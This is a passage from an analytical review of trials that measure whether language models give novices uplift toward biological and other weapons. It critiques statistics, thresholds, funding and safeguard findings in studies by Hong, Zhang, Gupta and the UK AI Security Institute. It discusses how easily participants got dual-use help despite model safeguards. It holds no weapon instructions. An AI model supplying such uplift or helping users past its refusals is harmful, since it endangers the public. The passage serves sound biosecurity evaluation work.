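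All these tests were one-sided, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for having four secondary outcomes, because each measured a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have met it. They write in their discussion that access to models "did improve" cell culture performance, which is a stronger claim than a p-value of 0.059 supports. But the timing results also suggest an improvement. In an exploratory analysis planned in advance, the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four.

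In the model group, the odds of success at cell culture were about 1.8 times those in the internet-only group. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with a similar gain, about 1.9 times the odds, although both estimates are uncertain.

Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. They had registered one milestone for each task, and the model group was ahead on three of the four:

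| Milestone | Internet-only group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers then divided the four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group was ahead on all but one, the last step in cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 out of 17.) A statistical analysis of how far people got in each task put the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

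The model group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks, so an early lead can carry through many steps. The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. For virus production, the groups were level on the registered milestone, which required at least 25% on a measure of efficiency, but the model group was ahead on the list of steps, which required only 5%.

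Progress through the steps still suggests how a model might help. More people with a model than without one began each task, worked out what to ask for and reached the later stages, but eight weeks may have been too short for this to affect how many finished. The trial can't show whether an attacker with a year to spare would turn that head start into a success or get stuck at the same final step.

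### The pooled estimate

After the main result was uninformative, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a loose assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. Their model allowed for differences in ability between people and let the results from each task influence the estimates for the others.

They estimate that access to models makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. (The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the one for the main outcome, but it comes from a different calculation.)

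The pooled estimate uses far more data than the core-sequence result, which is based on the nine people who completed that sequence. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. By a rough calculation, more than half of the information in the five comparisons comes from pipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. If models help less with harder work, as the cloning result weakly suggests, the average may overstate how much they could help an attacker.

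Gains can also compound across tasks. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be nearly three times as likely. The researchers' own estimate for the core sequence is much lower, at 1.32 times, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues say their data probably exclude an average effect above 2.6 on tasks like these. That limit applies to average novices using models from mid-2025, and an unusually capable person might gain more. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone may not improve results. Better training might improve them, and the researchers accept that four hours may have been too little for people to learn to get the best from the models.

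Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had a model lowered their estimate of how much it was helping, while those without one became more certain that a model would have helped them.

### Changed thresholds and funding

Hong and colleagues changed several rules during the trial. On the second day, when few people were passing the pipetting test, they introduced an easier standard for moving on. They lowered the amount of DNA required in cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. As a result, 14 people in the model group met the final standard for that task, while only ten met the milestone that was meant to be intermediate.

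The researchers relaxed the threshold for success after the data were in, which is normally a serious warning sign. However, they did so before they knew who had used a model, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either group. They do not report how many people would have met the original threshold. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so counting a few people differently could have altered the main result in either direction.

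The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, funded the study along with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was co-sponsoring the study through the Forum. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff at six technology companies helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests and say the funders had no authority over the design.

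AI companies would generally benefit from a finding that their models do not help novices build viruses. The registered plan and blinded testing make it hard for that interest to affect the results, and the researchers published their analysis code. Readers can check this trial far more thoroughly than Anthropic's planning trials. The choice of tasks and the length of the study are harder to protect from influence, because researchers make those decisions before collecting any data.

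### What the trial left out

The tasks were easier than building a dangerous virus in some important ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or use the product of one task in the next. Active Site notes that the virus they produced is generally simpler to make than more dangerous ones. Success rates for building a dangerous virus would presumably be lower in both groups, and the trial did not test whether a model would help with the omitted steps.

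*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, identifies another gap. A novice might use a model to design an experiment and then have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In that case, the physical difficulties that defeated most of Active Site's participants would largely disappear, and the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks would matter more. The commentary calls for a trial of the whole process. (It also describes the 1.42 estimate as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but the figure refers to completing a task.)

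People with a biology degree may be more worrying users than novices. They could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and might already have the manual skills novices lack. Brent and McKelvey complain that existing tests overlook this group. Active Site suggests extending its method to people with more training, such as PhD students.

### The UK AI Security Institute's laboratory work

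The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported more striking results, but in less detail. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a comparison in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a leading model as for people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This is a desk-based result, although it is easy to mistake for a laboratory one. The institute scores protocols from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning that an essential component is missing. To validate the scores, it checked in a laboratory whether selected protocols were feasible, but it does not claim that the novices carried out their own protocols. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* blurs this distinction by reporting that the institute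 tested the capability in a "real-world wet lab".

Transformer also writes that models make success almost five times more likely, but 4.7 is an odds ratio. If 10% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% of the model group did, a risk ratio of 3.4. If 50% of the internet-only group did, the model group's rate would be 82%, a risk ratio of 1.6. The institute does not give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell which example is closer.

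The institute's evidence on physical work is more limited. According to Transformer, the institute says its internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. This finding does not measure uplift without the number of participants and the success rate of an internet-only group. Novices in the Active Site trial also succeeded at hard tasks, but about equally often with and without a model. The institute said it hoped to publish more of this research.

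The institute also reports that models are up to 90% better than human experts at advising people whose experiments have gone wrong. This figure compares a model's advice with an expert's, but a novice still has to describe the problem correctly and act on the answer. The institute's DNA design tests are more consistent with the Active Site trial. Models could find the right sequences online but struggled to complete a design, sometimes joining the pieces in the wrong order. Active Site's participants ran into similar errors in the cloning task.

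As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The most recent models in the Active Site trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had Opus 4.1 for only the final week. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, which would show whether newer models can help more people complete the cloning task.

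## Two desk-based studies of 2026: large gains on test questions, no material gain on biological attack plans

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that novices with models were no more likely than those without to complete the core tasks in a laboratory trial. In a study published the same month, Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation but had participants answer hard biology questions at a computer, and people with models did several times better. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported no material uplift for biological weapons in a much larger group of people who wrote attack plans. Zhang's and Gupta's teams scored different kinds of work and used very different rules for deciding what counts as uplift.

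### Ten people and two hundred questions

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran the question study with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. They counted anyone who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments as a novice. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through about 200 written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each.

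The questions came from eight task sets, some public and some private, on subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments and handling human pathogens. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also use a Google tool to generate a research report once an hour. Most earlier studies gave people a single model, so their participants could not check one model's answer against another's.

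The ten people who answered questions alternated between conditions, using models for one task and only the internet for the next. Comparing each person's results across conditions removes the differences in ability that made RAND's results so imprecise. But the alternation was fixed instead of random, and people could apply what they had learned from a model to their next internet-only question, which would shrink the gap between conditions. They also knew when they were working without a model, and they earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, so they may have given up sooner on those questions, which would widen the gap. The 47 people who did the longer tasks couldn't carry over what they learned from a model, because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

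Ten people can produce a precise estimate if they answer enough questions, but that precision mostly reflects variation between questions, not between people. Most of the ten were staff working in person, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, which few members of the public have.

### 4.16 times what?

According to the abstract, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Reported accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The two figures are consistent. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%.

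Zhang and colleagues give a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio, which needs the same conversion. With a starting accuracy of 5%, this corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with models, or a risk ratio of 2.4 to 5.3. The gain is large on any of these measures and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The mistake has spread all the same. *From Protocol to Pipette* says that novices with models were "roughly 4x more accurate", and Gupta and colleagues list the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. The exaggeration is modest in this case but gets much worse as scores rise, as the study's results on individual tasks show. The last two columns are calculated here from the published scores, treating each score as a success rate:

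| Task | Internet-only group | Model group | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Anyone who read the odds ratio for the coding task as "17.5 times more accurate" would be claiming a score of nearly 300%.

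Zhang and colleagues adjusted the overall figures of 5% and 17% "for variability" without explaining how. On the five question sets for which they state a score, people with models averaged between 25% and 42%, well above the overall 17%. A statistical model that estimates how a typical person would do on a typical question can produce such a difference, because a few easy questions raise a plain average. The overall figures are therefore best read as a summary of the size of the effect, not as the share of questions people got right.

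Strict marking also kept the internet-only scores low. On three of the question sets, participants had to choose every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing at random about five statements would succeed one time in 32, or 3%, so the internet-only score of 5.1% on the virology questions may be little better than guessing. From such a low base, even a moderate gain in points produces a large ratio. But the marking did not create the gain, because Zhang and colleagues also measured how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and people with models were closer to the right answer on all three sets.

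### Beating the experts, and losing to the models

Biology experts had answered four of the question sets using the internet but no models, and novices with models outscored them on three. The novices averaged 28% to the experts' 22% on the virology questions, and 41% to 31% on the pathogen questions. The experts scored higher on general molecular biology, with 33% to the novices' 25%.

However, the experts spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices could take an hour and a half. Extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the internet-only novices had just as long and their scores hardly improved as they worked. But novices with models did improve with time on most task sets, so some of their lead over the experts may come from the longer sessions. The novices recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, and comparing their first guesses with the experts'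 answers would be fairer. It would also help to know how experts do with a model, since an expert who wanted to cause harm could use one too.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. They scored 49% to the novices' 25% on the molecular biology questions, and 61% to 42% on a set of practical laboratory questions. This seems to be partly because people did not know when to trust a model. Most reported checking the models' answers, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. If so, uplift could grow even without better models, as users learned to stop overruling them.

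Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, appears to be an exception. Novices with models scored 28% on its biology-related questions, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models work especially well together on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped using this set early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online, so some of the novices' advantage over the model alone may have come from published answers. Leaked questions are less likely to explain the overall gap between novices with and without models, because both groups could search the web.

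Participants with models were also more confident throughout and rated the tasks as easier. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. A novice who follows a model's advice with complete certainty and is wrong more than half the time would still have trouble with any job that takes many correct steps in a row.

### The long task

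People with models did not outscore those with only the internet on the longest task, a virology design problem that began with two hours of reading, followed by six connected parts. The internet-only group averaged 58% and the model group 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The internet-only group's average was higher throughout the task.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed the main obstacle by giving every participant the published paper the task was built around, so that participants only had to interpret it, not find it. This is plausible, and it would mean that much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right information. Providing the paper also makes the task a poor guide to what an unaided novice could do, since models working alone found the relevant literature.

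The comparison could also easily have missed a real gain, because the study lists only 15 participants for this task. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the final part, and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria for the human participants. A null result from so few people, with a flaw in the materials, is weak evidence that models don't help with long tasks. Still, this task is the closest the study came to testing sustained work, so the lack of a visible gain is worth following up.

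One of the coding tasks also showed no gain, because both groups scored zero. The published count of gains on seven of eight task sets combines three coding tasks into one set, and people with models did better on the other two coding tasks.

### Did the safeguards fail?

The study's most alarming claim is that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Scale AI repeats this as "nearly 90% indicating no meaningful barriers". The evidence is weaker than either version suggests, because the 89.6% are participants in whose notes a language model found no mention of trouble with refusals. Some may have met refusals without writing about them. Others may have met none because many of the questions covered ordinary biology, which safeguards aren't meant to block.

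The percentage cannot be a share of the study's 57 participants, either. In the same results, 83.1% of people with models checked the models' answers, and no whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives that figure. All the percentages for the model group fit a total of 77, so the researchers presumably counted some people more than once. The label "LLM refusal" also appears for 22% of the internet-only group, who had no model that could refuse them, so either the label means something unexpected or the labelling was unreliable.

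The participants' scores show that they got a great deal of help from models with safeguards on. But the study does not show how often safeguards would stop someone who asked for something dangerous. It also suggests that plausible wrong answers would deter misuse better than refusals do, but this was not tested because no group received such answers.

### From questions to plans at Amazon

Amazon's safety framework requires safeguards if a model could give people "material" uplift towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what other public research and tools provide. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set out to devise a test for "material" uplift. They tested an unnamed Amazon model before its release.

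Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants (the group sizes they publish add up to 531). Participants who planned a biological attack had to have taken at least one college course in microbiology or a related subject, but could not have finished a biology degree. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's instructions, and people with a lot of it would not need them. Many of the ten people who answered questions for Zhang and colleagues would not have qualified.

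Everyone in a given weapon domain worked on the same scenario. In the biological one, the attacker acted alone with $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The scenario fixed the weapon and the target, so the study could not measure whether the model helped people choose them. Participants worked in three groups:

- Group A planned for six hours with only the internet, then returned on a second day to revise their plans for four hours with the model.
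- Group B planned with only the internet and did not return.
- Group C planned with the model from the start and did not return.

To test whether the model helped people write a plan, the researchers compared Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. To test whether it helped people improve one, they compared Group A's revised plans with the same people's originals. The biology comparisons used 49 plans written with the model, 90 written without it, and 45 revisions. A summary table lists the study as a randomized trial, but the description of how participants were assigned mentions only an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models.

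The grading was more careful than in any earlier planning study. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security scored each plan, and another expert joined if two scores were far apart. None of them knew whether the plan's author had used the model, as facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed this and plans followed a common format. Technical experts were also told not to penalise short notes if the author could evidently have supplied the detail with more time. This reduces the advantage that wordy chatbot answers may have had in OpenAI's and Anthropic's trials, though it could also hide a real gain in completeness.

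### Four conditions for a finding of uplift

Experts scored every stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, among other measures, and then judged the plan as a whole. To find material uplift, Gupta and colleagues required at least one of these measures to meet four conditions:

- The gain from writing with the model is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.
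- That gain is at least 10% of the measure's scale, meaning one point from 0 to 10 or ten percentage points from 0% to 100%.
- The gain from revising with the model is also significant after correction.
- That gain, too, is at least 10% of the scale.

Suppose novices who write a plan with a model average 6 out of 10 for accuracy, those who write one without it average 4, and people who revise an existing plan with the model go from 4 to 4.8. Writing with the model gains 20% of the scale, twice the rule's threshold, but revising gains only 8%. The result on this measure is "no material uplift", even though an attacker could use the model from the start and get the full benefit.

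The rule also makes uplift harder to detect when the model helps equally with both. The next table uses invented scores with the group sizes of Amazon's biological study. It assumes that scores from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that changes between a person's two plans vary by the same amount, and that the researchers correct for 29 measures. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many they corrected for, but their grading scheme implies 29 for a biological plan. The figures are the chances that one measure passes:

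| True gain in both tests | Passes the writing test | Passes the revising test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% | 26% | 6% |
| 1.5 points | 57% | 75% | 46% |
| 2 points | 90% | 98% | 89% |

A model with a true gain of one point, the threshold for a material gain under the rule, would pass only 6% of the time, mainly because of the correction for 29 measures. With groups of this size, the observed gain in the writing test has to reach about 1.4 points to be significant, so the one-point requirement has no effect. A model that helps with many stages has more chances to pass, because one measure is enough. But expert scores for the same plan tend to rise and fall together, so the extra chances help less than they would if the scores were independent.

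Gupta and colleagues defend the double requirement as protection against mistaking noise for a real improvement. It does protect against a weakness in their design. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work. Anthropic's internet-only participants scored higher when they had more time. Because the requirement includes a gain in the writing test as well, extra time alone can't produce a finding of uplift. A simpler remedy would have been to bring Group B back for a second day with only the internet.

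### Biology below the line, radiological above it

Only the radiological plans met the rule. Gupta and colleagues also applied further criteria to the plans that people had written or revised with the model. These are the results for the main ones, with the threshold for each likelihood in brackets:

| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level or better | Likelihood of delivery | Likelihood of mass casualties |
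|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | – |

The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material across a border, so its plans had no casualty estimate, and "delivery" means delivery of the material.

The expert-level ratings describe the instruction people got from the model, but they don't measure uplift, because the researchers rated no comparable material from the internet-only group. The likelihoods are only estimates, and the experts disagreed widely. Technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while security experts gave them about 20%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure in each case.

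For biological plans, some of the measures could not have shown material uplift. Technical experts put the chance of delivery at 7% for plans made with the model, so even if plans made without it had no chance, the gain would have been seven percentage points, and the rule required ten. A rise from 1% to 7% would have made success seven times as likely and still have failed the test. Measures such as accuracy and completeness could have met the rule, so a finding of material uplift in biology was still possible, but the rule did not account for relative gains on the measures closest to actual harm.

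A separate problem is that the likelihood thresholds were easier for the model to cross in domains where past attackers had failed more often. Gupta and colleagues set them at the share of known past plots in which the attackers used a weapon or caused many casualties. In biology, attackers used a weapon in 23 of 89 plots, so the threshold for delivery was 26%. For radiological weapons it was 3 of 42, so the threshold was 7%. The biological plans, at 7% for delivery and 2.6% for casualties, would have been roughly level with the radiological threshold for delivery and above the one for casualties.

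The biological result still has some value. The study was far larger than RAND's, and a model that made novices' biological plans dramatically better on several measures would probably have passed the study's test for material uplift. But "no material uplift" is a much weaker finding than "no uplift", and the study could easily have missed a gain of around one point on several measures.

In the other domains, the results also depended heavily on the choice of tests. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but Gupta and colleagues detected no technical gain. In at least one domain, the model had significant but opposite effects on writing plans and revising them, so it apparently made plans worse in one of the two tests.

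### Reading Amazon's paper with care

The paper labels some criteria differently from one table to the next. Material uplift is C0 in the results and C4 in the description of the scoring. Reliability is C6 where the researchers define it and C3 where they report it, and a note to the results gives it another criterion's threshold. Readers can work out what each label means, but the inconsistency makes a complicated rule harder to check.

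The paper is less reliable about other people's studies. It says RAND tested GPT-4, but RAND's researchers, Mouton and colleagues, did not name the models they used, and the paper's comparison table lists them as anonymous. It describes OpenAI's evaluation as qualitative, without control groups or randomization, but the same table correctly lists it as a randomized trial of 100 people. It also credits the study by Zhang and colleagues to "Arora et al." These mistakes do not affect Amazon's data, but they make the earlier research look less rigorous than it was and the Amazon study look more novel.

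After the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that follow-up testing "confirmed" the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they don't give the number of participants or their scores. The mitigations may well have worked, but the rule is hard enough to satisfy that an unchanged model could also have fallen short on a retest. Under the assumptions in the invented example, a measure with a true gain of 1.5 points would fail to satisfy the rule in a second round of testing 54% of the time, even if nobody had changed the model.

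## Which differences explain the disagreement

Amazon found no material uplift in biological attack plans, while Anthropic found that people planning a similar attack scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4. Neither company need be wrong, because they used different models, time limits, graders and rules. Almost any two studies in this field differ in as many ways, as a comparison of the main ones shows:

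| Study | Participants | Internet-only group could use | Model and restrictions | Task and outcome | Rule for a finding | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 36 researchers in 12 teams | English-language internet | Two models from 2023, refusals on | Attack plan, scored 1 to 9 | p below 0.05 | −0.22 points (−1.25 to +0.80) |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet, no generative AI | GPT-4, unrestricted for experts only | Five research questions, accuracy scored 1 to 10 | p below 0.05 after Bonferroni correction | Experts +0.88 points (−0.1 to +1.8), students +0.25 (−0.7 to +1.2) |
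| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 non-experts per group | Basic internet resources | Claude Opus 4, apparently unrestricted | Attack plan, scored 0% to 100% | Ratio of average scores, acceptable up to 2.8 | +38 points (25 to 51) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet | ChatGPT o1 | One basic laboratory procedure, success or failure | None | 3 of 5 against 2 of 5, +20 points (−32 to +60) |
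| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, no chatbots or AI search summaries | Leading models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | Three laboratory tasks, share completing all | p below 0.05 on one registered outcome | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Internet | A leading model | Written protocol, feasible or not | None stated | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
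| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet, no AI search summaries | Several models of mid-2025, safeguards on | Test questions and coding tasks, accuracy | 95% interval, no threshold for concern | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | 139 people with a little college biology | Traditional search engine | Unnamed Amazon model before release | Attack plan, scored on many measures | Significant after correction and at least 10% of the scale, for both writing and revising | No measure met the rule |

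The intervals in the first four rows are calculations from the researchers' results, not figures the researchers published. OpenAI's intervals also depend on the spread of scores assumed earlier.

### How much could be chance

The next table puts the results on one scale, in standard deviations, to show how much of the disagreement chance explains. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the group's average. For outcomes that people either achieve or don't, the usual conversion is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55, which treats success as passing a threshold on an underlying scale of performance.

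"Detectable" means the study had 80% power to find an effect of that size. The first of the two columns applies the same test to every study (two-sided, at the 5% level, with no correction), and the second applies each study's own rule.

| Study | Size of groups | Detectable, same test for all | Detectable, study's own rule | Observed effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 and 8 teams | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 (−1.4 to 0.9) |
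| OpenAI, experts | 25 and 25 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| OpenAI, students | 25 and 25 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | about 9 and 9 | 1.4 | – | 2.9 (1.9 to 3.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 (−0.9 to 0.6) |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | 0.4 | – | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.1) |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Gupta and colleagues, writing test | 49 and 90 | 0.5 | 0.7 | – |

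RAND's exercise could reliably detect an effect only if it was large enough for the average team with a model to beat about 95% of the teams without one. OpenAI could have detected an effect half that size if it had run a single test of average accuracy instead of many tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues had three times as many people per group as OpenAI, but on the same test they could not detect an effect any smaller than that, because they counted only people who had completed all three tasks. If they had scored overall progress, they could have detected an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations.

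Most of these results are compatible. The intervals from RAND, OpenAI and the laboratory trial overlap widely, and a modest benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would fit all of them. The UK AI Security Institute and Zhang and colleagues used different tasks and got almost the same result.

Two gaps are harder to explain by chance. The first is between the laboratory trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues. If the true effect were the same in both, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, and using the trial's pooled estimate instead of its main outcome hardly changes that figure. The second is between Anthropic's result for Opus 4 and nearly every other result. Even the gap between the Opus 4 result and that of Zhang and colleagues has a p-value below 0.01.

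Anthropic's result is also difficult to reconcile with Amazon's. A gain of 2.9 standard deviations would almost certainly have passed Amazon's test of writing a plan, so Amazon could have reached its verdict only if the model had done little for people revising one. Part of the difference may come from the unit, since the same gain equals more standard deviations when participants' scores vary less. If the scores of Opus 4's users had varied as much as those of the people who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 20 points, the gain would be 1.9 standard deviations, which would still be the largest in the table.

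### Newer models

Improvements in models don't explain why the laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' questions gave different results. Participants in both studies could use the same leading models of mid-2025, and the laboratory group eventually got GPT-5 as well. Only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Opus 4, and the researchers found that using it made no significant difference to the results.

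Differences between models clearly can affect the results, though. In Anthropic's closely matched trials, the scores of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 users differed by 21 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations, which is more than the gap between the results of the laboratory trial and those of Zhang and colleagues. Even if Anthropic's use of an early version of Sonnet 4 exaggerated the difference, two years of progress in models could easily turn a null result into a large gain.

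Models improved between 2024 and 2026, which may well explain why RAND and OpenAI found so little uplift and some later desk-based studies found so much. But Amazon tested one of the newest models in the table and found no material uplift in biology, so a study's date doesn't predict its result very well.

A model can also change while a study is running. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity experiment when the model began refusing more requests, though its name had stayed the same. The developer had updated it, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Of the nine problems the practitioners raised, Paskov and colleagues classed only this one as native to language models, with little or no precedent in trials of other things. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), RAND's working-paper version of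 the interview study, lists versioned evaluation infrastructure among the solutions researchers are developing.

### Answers, plans and laboratory work

The laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' study both tested novices and used some of the same models, but they gave participants different tasks. This is the most conspicuous difference between the two studies and the best-supported explanation for the gap in their results. The laboratory results are too mixed, however, to conclude simply that models supply information and that hands-on skill is what limits people.

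Cell culture showed a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, even though it requires manual technique. Cloning showed no gain, partly because the models gave wrong information about DNA sequences. Yet Zhang and colleagues found their largest gain on a coding task that also involved DNA sequences. Models of the same generation were therefore very useful for one problem involving sequences and of little use for another, and manual skill can explain only part of that difference.

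Hong and colleagues suggest another reason why test scores may overstate how much models help in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and a novice can give them to a model unchanged. Participants in the laboratory trial received only a goal, so they had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong and think of the next question. A model that answers expert questions well may help novices much less when they have to come up with the questions themselves.

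If difficulty in asking the right questions were the main obstacle, attack plans should show small gains too, because planners also start from a goal. Amazon's biological result fits this prediction, but Anthropic's results do not, and the UK AI Security Institute's gain in written protocols doesn't fit it well either. The difficulty probably matters, but it can't fully explain the disagreement.

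Even within one study, the result can depend on which outcome is measured. In the study of 153 people, the group with a language model did slightly worse than the control group when the researchers counted completed sequences, but led at 21 of 22 steps when they counted partial progress. The large gain Anthropic found likewise depends on giving credit for partly correct plans, since every plan in both groups had at least one critical failure.

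### What participants already knew

Experts might gain more from a model than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, or less because they already know most of what it could tell them. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, which suggests the former, but only the experts had the unrestricted model, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

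The laboratory trial is a cleaner but narrower test. Hong and colleagues checked whether access to models helped some participants more than others at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. They found no sign that prior experience of biology (p = 0.27) or non-verbal reasoning (p = 0.90) changed the effect. But all the participants were novices, so they were comparing people who had a little experience with people who had almost none. Testing for such differences also takes far more participants than testing for the main effect.

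Amazon excluded anyone with a biology degree, and Gupta and colleagues give two reasons. The better one is that companies' safety frameworks focus on people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The other is that including experts would inflate the measured effect by mixing their existing ability with the model's help. That would be true of a study without an internet-only group. If the study also has a group of equally expert people working without the model, the comparison subtracts what they already knew.

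Nobody has published scores from a trial in which experts and novices used the same models on the same tasks, with an internet-only group for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o trial came close, but its published text lacks the details needed to judge the result. Differences in expertise could therefore reasonably explain the disagreement, but there is little direct evidence for or against this.

### Refusals

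Refusals can't explain why participants gained little from models in the laboratory trial but a lot in Zhang and colleagues' study. The laboratory participants used models with safety classifiers switched off, while the people answering questions in the other study used models with ordinary safeguards. If refusals were the main reason for small effects, the laboratory participants should have gained more. Refusals could still have narrowed the gap between the two studies.

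Refusals, along with the paper that everyone received, may have contributed to why participants showed no gain on Zhang and colleagues' long virology task. When the researchers ran four models on that task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could switch models, so one model's refusal would not necessarily have stopped them, but they may have had less help on this task than on the others.

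OpenAI's data don't make clear how much refusals held its students back. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors about ten times as often among students as among experts. When OpenAI had GPT-4 look for the same problems, it flagged 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. By GPT-4's count, the students' standard model and the experts' unrestricted model had these problems at much more similar rates, so the difference between the cohorts' gains needs some other explanation. Neither count includes questions that students didn't ask because they expected a refusal.

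Only Anthropic's first trial, with Claude 3, varied restrictions while keeping the participants and task the same. In that trial, only the group without safeguards did slightly better than the internet-only group. Anthropic published no scores, but Gupta and colleagues list the trial as having 30 participants in three groups. If they are right (their account of other studies has several errors), the trial could reliably detect only effects above about 1.3 standard deviations. Teams in RAND's study complained about refusals and returned to Google, so restrictions probably contributed to its null result, by an unknown amount.

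### Time, training and pay

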